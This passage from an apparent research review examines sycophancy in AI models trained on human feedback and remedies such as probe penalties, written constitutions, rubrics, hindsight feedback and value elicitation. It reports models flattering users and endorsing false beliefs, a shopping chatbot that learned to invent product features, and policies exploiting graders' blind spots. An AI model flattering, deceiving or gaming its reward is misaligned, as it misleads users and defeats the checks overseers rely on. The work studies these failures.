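|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One reply or conversation | Belief in being right, intention to make amends, intention to return | No |
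| Ibrahim and colleagues | Up to three weeks | Social satisfaction, humility, where people would seek advice | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Liking, attachment, emotional and social health | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | One conversation in ordinary use | Signs of false beliefs or of actions against the user's values | Only when the user expressed it in the conversation |

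The longer trials are also less open to the charge of paternalism, because participants reported their own loneliness or satisfaction. But a person can be lonelier and still think the conversations were worth having, and these measures would not show that.

Regret is also an imperfect standard. A sensible message can go badly because the recipient was in a bad mood, and the sender may then blame the advice. The later judgement may also be no wiser than the earlier one. In the worst cases, people may feel no regret, so judging by regret alone would count those conversations as successes. Most users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs during conversations with Claude kept believing them, even after some had lost money or damaged relationships, and such conversations kept their high ratings.

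A choice deserves less deference when the person is mistaken about what she is choosing. Someone who asks for an impartial opinion and receives flattery has not chosen flattery. Participants who called a sycophantic model objective were in roughly this position, so telling them the truth would not have overridden an informed choice.

Following the majority also overrides some people's choices. In the test of three chatbots, 45.4% of people preferred the neutral or the challenging one. A developer who offered only the sycophantic style would deny them the assistant they picked.

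## Ways to change what is rewarded

KL penalties and ensembles leave rater bias in place because they treat the raters' choices as correct. To remove the bias, a developer needs information about good answers from somewhere other than a rater's first reaction. It could come from a detector trained to recognise flattery, a written standard, the same rater's later judgment, or a program that checks the answer. Any of these can be wrong, and training can exploit their errors as it exploits a reward model's.

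### Penalising agreement

The most direct remedy is to keep the reward model and subtract points for the unwanted feature. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this with a probe that reads the reward model's internal activity while it scores a response. The probe produces a score S, which is positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others. The new reward is

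r − λS,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They trained the probe on about 400 labelled examples. Opinion questions alone would have taught it to penalise all agreement, even agreement that the earth is round, so they added questions where only agreeing with a mistake counted as sycophantic. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

In the main test, a chat model commented on 300 poems after the user said he liked or disliked each one. GPT-4 judged whether these comments were more positive than those the model wrote without knowing his opinion. If his opinion had no influence, the comments would be more positive equally often whether he said he liked or disliked the poem. The researchers used UltraRM, an open reward model with 13 billion parameters, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 32. The user's opinion influenced the comments more as n increased, and less with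 the penalty.

About a quarter of the probe's training examples were also comments on poems, though different poems, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of flattery. In those examples, neutral comments always counted as the honest answer, even if the poem was superb, so a probe trained this way might also discourage deserved praise. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on feedback quality for later work.

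Shapira and colleagues worked out how large such a penalty needs to be. Their corrected reward is r − λA on prompts where the user believes something false, and A is again 1 for agreement and 0 for correction. They asked for the policy that agrees no more often than the base policy and otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the policy that RLHF would have produced. The penalty that achieves this is

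λ = max{0, τ log(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ and m₀ are again the averages of exp(r/τ) among the base policy's agreeing and correcting responses.

In the earlier example, raters chose agreement with the brain myth 60% of the time, which gave every agreeing answer a reward 0.41 higher than every correction. The ratio m₁/m₀ is 1.5 when the pressure 1/τ is 1, and 1.5¹⁰ when it is 10. Multiplying the ratio's logarithm by τ gives a penalty of 0.41 in both cases, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. The table also covers the mixed case, in which nine in ten agreeing answers lose to corrections and the other tenth, perhaps better written, usually win.

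| Raters' choices | Pressure (1/τ) | Agreement without the penalty | Penalty λ | Agreement with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement wins 60 to 40 | 1 | 39% | 0.41 | 30% |
| | 5 | 76% | 0.41 | 30% |
| | 10 | 96% | 0.41 | 30% |
| Mixed | 1 | 27% | 0 | 27% |
| | 5 | 86% | 0.54 | 30% |
| | 10 | 99.9% | 0.76 | 30% |

With the penalty, agreement returns to its base rate of 30% wherever training would have raised it. In the mixed case at high pressure, though, nearly all of that 30% consists of persuasive endorsements of the myth, which were only 3% of the base policy's responses. The penalty is the same for clumsy and persuasive endorsements, so the reward still favours the persuasive ones.

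The correction also preserves any sycophancy the base policy had. Yang and colleagues' small models sided with the user on most opinion questions before preference training, so restoring that rate would achieve little. A developer can choose a larger λ to lower agreement further, but under strong pressure small errors in λ have large effects. In the 60-to-40 example at a pressure of 10, a penalty of 0.3 gives 55% agreement and a penalty of 0.5 gives 14%.

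Calculating λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This penalty guarantees only that agreement doesn't rise on average, so agreement could still rise on some prompts. They proved these results for the ideal policy and have not tested the correction in a full training run. They cite the poem experiment as support, but in it Papadatos and Freedman applied a graded score to matters of taste and chose λ by a different rule.

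The correction depends on a reliable detector, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit its mistakes. People often endorse a belief indirectly, for example by mentioning only the evidence that supports it. Suppose the detector misses one in 20 agreeing answers. At a pressure of 10, with λ still at 0.41, agreement rises from 30% to 62%, and three-quarters of the agreeing answers are now ones the detector misses.

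### Written standards and AI judges

Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to take feedback from explicit rules or AI models instead of from people who favour agreement. The best-known method of this kind is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution. A language model revises its own answers to fit the principles, then compares answers in pairs and picks the better match from each pair. A reward model learns from these choices, and training continues as in RLHF.

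The original version of constitutional AI replaced human judgements of harmlessness but kept human judgements of helpfulness. Sharma and colleagues later found that raters comparing answers for helpfulness favoured those that matched the user's beliefs. Principles can also be too vague to settle a case. One version drew its constitution from statements that members of the public proposed and voted on, and it included a principle to choose the response with the most good qualities.

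A rubric is more specific. It divides the standard into separate criteria, often written for a single prompt, and the reward is the total points for the criteria that a judge marks as met. For the wedding speech, a rubric might give 3 points for saying that the speech is too long, 2 for suggesting a cut and 1 for naming something that works. The frank answer would score 6, and simple praise would score 1. But a lenient judge might also give 6 points to four paragraphs of praise that end by mentioning that the man could drop the stag night story if twenty minutes ever felt a little long. He would probably still think the speech was fine.

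Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings where a policy can exploit a judge's blind spots, for instance by meeting some requirements and ignoring others. Their classification does not show how often this happens. A badly chosen criterion can also do harm when no policy exploits it, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' guideline on social harmony did.

Wang and colleagues point out that AI feedback also passes on the judge's blind spots and verbal habits. The evidence is mixed on whether these include a bias toward agreement. Papadatos and Freedman repeated the poem test on a smaller scale with Starling-RM, an open reward model trained only on AI judgements. Best-of-n sampling with Starling-RM made the comments less sycophantic even without the penalty. UltraRM, which was trained partly on human choices, had made them more sycophantic.

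This could mean that AI judges reward agreement less than people do. But the model that supplied Starling-RM's training data was prone to sycophancy. Starling-RM is also only about half the size of UltraRM, so it may have been too weak to learn the preference. And a chat model trained against Starling-RM with reinforcement learning became slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from.

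An AI judge's verdict can also depend on the order in which it sees the options. In a check on 20 poems, researchers asked GPT-4 which of two comments was more positive. Reversing the order of the comments changed its verdict in 17.5% of cases, and in 27.5% when they asked it to reason first. Averaging the verdicts from both orders corrects for this bias, but the researchers could do this only because they knew to look for it.

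### Company standards in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that also explains the reasons for its principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes the document as the final authority on how Claude should behave and says all other training should be consistent with it. Claude models use the document to write example conversations and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on the results. According to Storyboard18, Anthropic asks Claude in the document to serve "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". If a model ranks responses by that standard, frank criticism of a speech can rank above praise even when most raters would have chosen the praise.

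Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Some Claude models almost never failed Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test of sycophancy, but they differ from other companies' models in many ways besides the constitution. To measure the constitution's effect, researchers would need to compare two models trained identically except for it, and Anthropic's announcement reports no such comparison.

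OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents as a public framework. Early in 2025, The Decoder reported that a new version called for "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". About two months later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw because the model flattered users, even though OpenAI was already using adherence to the Model Spec as one of its training rewards.

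*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. Such tests could reveal gaps between a model's behavior and the Model Spec before the model is released. They would become less informative if developers also trained models to pass them.

### Judging an answer by its outcome

Another remedy is to keep the person as the judge but ask for their judgment later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise customers, mainly on shopping. In each task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three products or none. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them.

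A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. For ordinary training, it gave its preference as soon as it had decided what to buy. For training with hindsight, it first found out how the purchase turned out. The researchers scored outcomes separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1, the maximum.

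Training the chatbot on immediate feedback raised the customer's satisfaction but pushed the outcome score below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training it on feedback given with hindsight improved both satisfaction and outcomes.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and scores 0. If it lies about the cheapest one, the customer expects a score of 1 but gets −1. The lie therefore scores one point higher than the honest answer under immediate feedback, but one point lower in hindsight.

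This can work even with an unreliable simulation. If the simulator wrongly reports a suitable television 20% of the time, the lie is still penalised, scoring 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 on average. But if the simulator consistently overrates one brand, training will favour steering customers towards that brand. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the outcome, because its claims do not enter the simulation, but its advice does influence which product the customer buys.

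The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people recruited online, with 100 people using each. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
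|---|---|---|
| Rating after deciding (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would see almost no difference between the two chatbots. This is some of the clearest evidence that asking people later can correct a reward, with their own later judgement as the standard. But the stakes were low, and participants shopped to meet requirements the researchers had assigned, choosing from set questions with prepared replies.

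The training also used a simulated customer, so it doesn't show how quickly real people's ratings would have taught the chatbot to make false claims. The simulated customer rewarded false claims because it had no way to check them. Replacing people with an AI judge therefore offers little protection if the judge has only the customer's information.

The benefits extended to some other tasks. On TrustLLM, a public set of tests, the average score for avoiding invented information was 0.44 before training. It rose to 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback and fell to 0.43 after training with immediate feedback. Sycophancy changed much less, falling from 68.5% before training to 66.7% with hindsight feedback.

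A table of features is enough to judge whether a television is suitable. But for the wedding speech, a simulator would have to predict the guests' reactions, and a language model that leans towards praise might predict that they would love it. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that unfold over several stages.

Asking real users later would avoid the simulator. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o rollback that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Later satisfaction could help a company choose between two versions of a popular assistant. Suppose the company asks users at the end of each month how glad they are to have used the assistant, on a five-point scale, and the more flattering version lowers the average by 0.1. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, about 1,600 users in each group would usually be enough to detect the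 difference.

Later ratings work less well as a reward for single answers. A user may have had dozens of conversations that month, and no one can tell from one rating which of them helped. People who have stopped using the assistant may not reply. Later ratings also miss users who never discover that an answer misled them, like those who kept their false beliefs after talking to Claude.

### Asking people what they value

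A developer can also ask people about their values directly, but quick survey answers are often slogans or guesses. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to get more considered answers. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and care about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open, and also quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she values.

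Researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. Each interview produced a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. One participant wanted the chatbot to help the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Another wanted it to help her find people with more life experience.

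Next, participants read stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. If most thought so, the researchers recorded the second value as wiser than the first in that context. These links form a "moral graph". To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, which gives more weight to links from highly ranked items.

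The abortion question shows how this differs from counting votes. Women who had considered or had an abortion mentioned "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value. As the researchers included judgements from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can identify relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts beforehand, though it is only one example.

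The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair position in the graph. Most also said they had learned something about other people's values. But participants could judge only the process and the graph, not the advice that would result, because nobody had yet trained a model on the graph.

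GPT-4's role is another weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. It conducted the interviews, drafted the cards and wrote the stories, and the researchers told it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants who agreed may have been responding to how well the story was told. A stronger test would include stories arguing for the change in each direction and check whether people still preferred the same value.

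Interviews that ask about people's past choices draw on both stated values and revealed preferences. Participants have to explain a value by describing times they acted on it, which makes it harder to claim a value they have never acted on. But they choose which times to describe, and may leave out times they went against the value.

### Rewards that a program can check

Verifiable rewards remove rater bias only from the part of an answer that a program checks. Wang and colleagues note that a program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Training on verifiable rewards also does not necessarily reduce sycophancy elsewhere, as Yang and colleagues found with OLMo 3.

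Personal advice has no such check. Suppose a woman asks whether to confront her sister about an unpaid loan. The right answer depends on how much she values the money and the relationship, so two people in the same position might need different advice. The outcome also depends on the sister and may take months to become clear. If they quarrel, nobody can find out whether they would have quarrelled anyway. Even if everyone knew what would happen, people could disagree about whether a frank quarrel is better than years of quiet resentment.

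A program can still check some of the facts in an answer. It can count the words in the wedding speech and confirm that the speech will take about twenty minutes, which would stop an assistant from claiming that it is short. But the assistant could state the length correctly, add that guests love a long speech, and pass the check. A developer who uses such checks therefore needs another standard for the rest of the answer.

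### Who sets the standard

All of these remedies replace a rater's choice with someone else's judgement, or with the rater's own judgement under other conditions. With an agreement penalty, the developer decides which beliefs are false and what counts as endorsing them. This is easy for the myth about the brain but much harder for a political dispute or a family argument. Under the researchers' outcome score in the shopping experiment, all suitable products at the same price counted equally, though a real customer might care about the brand.

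Few people write company standards. Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts and helped to revise it. Anthropic also consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models. The public had no vote on the result, and Anthropic can revise it at any time.

Ordinary RLHF isn't obviously more democratic than training a model to follow a published standard. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that its comparisons come from a small group of paid contractors, who follow instructions from an even smaller group of employees. A model's behaviour is also hard to trace back to any of their choices. A published standard is easier to challenge, because outsiders can read it and compare it with what the model does. When GPT-4o flattered its users, outsiders could show that this violated OpenAI's own published standard.

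However, a company that publishes its standard still decides what the standard says and how much weight to give it against users' approval, and usually runs the tests of whether the model complies. OpenAI had published its objection to flattery before April 2025, but outsiders could not see that the new reward encouraged it. To hold a company to its standard, outsiders would need information about the rewards and the test results, and a way to make the company act on what they found.

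Deliberation gives more people a say in the standard, but the organisers still choose the participants and the questions. A representative sample of Americans does not represent an assistant's users in India or Brazil. Even agreement across all three countries would not settle how an assistant should treat someone who disagrees with the majority, which is the objection from autonomy again.

Part of the standard could come from each user. A student who wants to learn programming could tell his assistant at the start of term to give him hints instead of solutions. The developer would then be enforcing the student's own stated value, and nobody else would have to decide what is good for him. But the night before a deadline he may ask the assistant to forget the rule, so the developer has to decide in advance which request it should follow.
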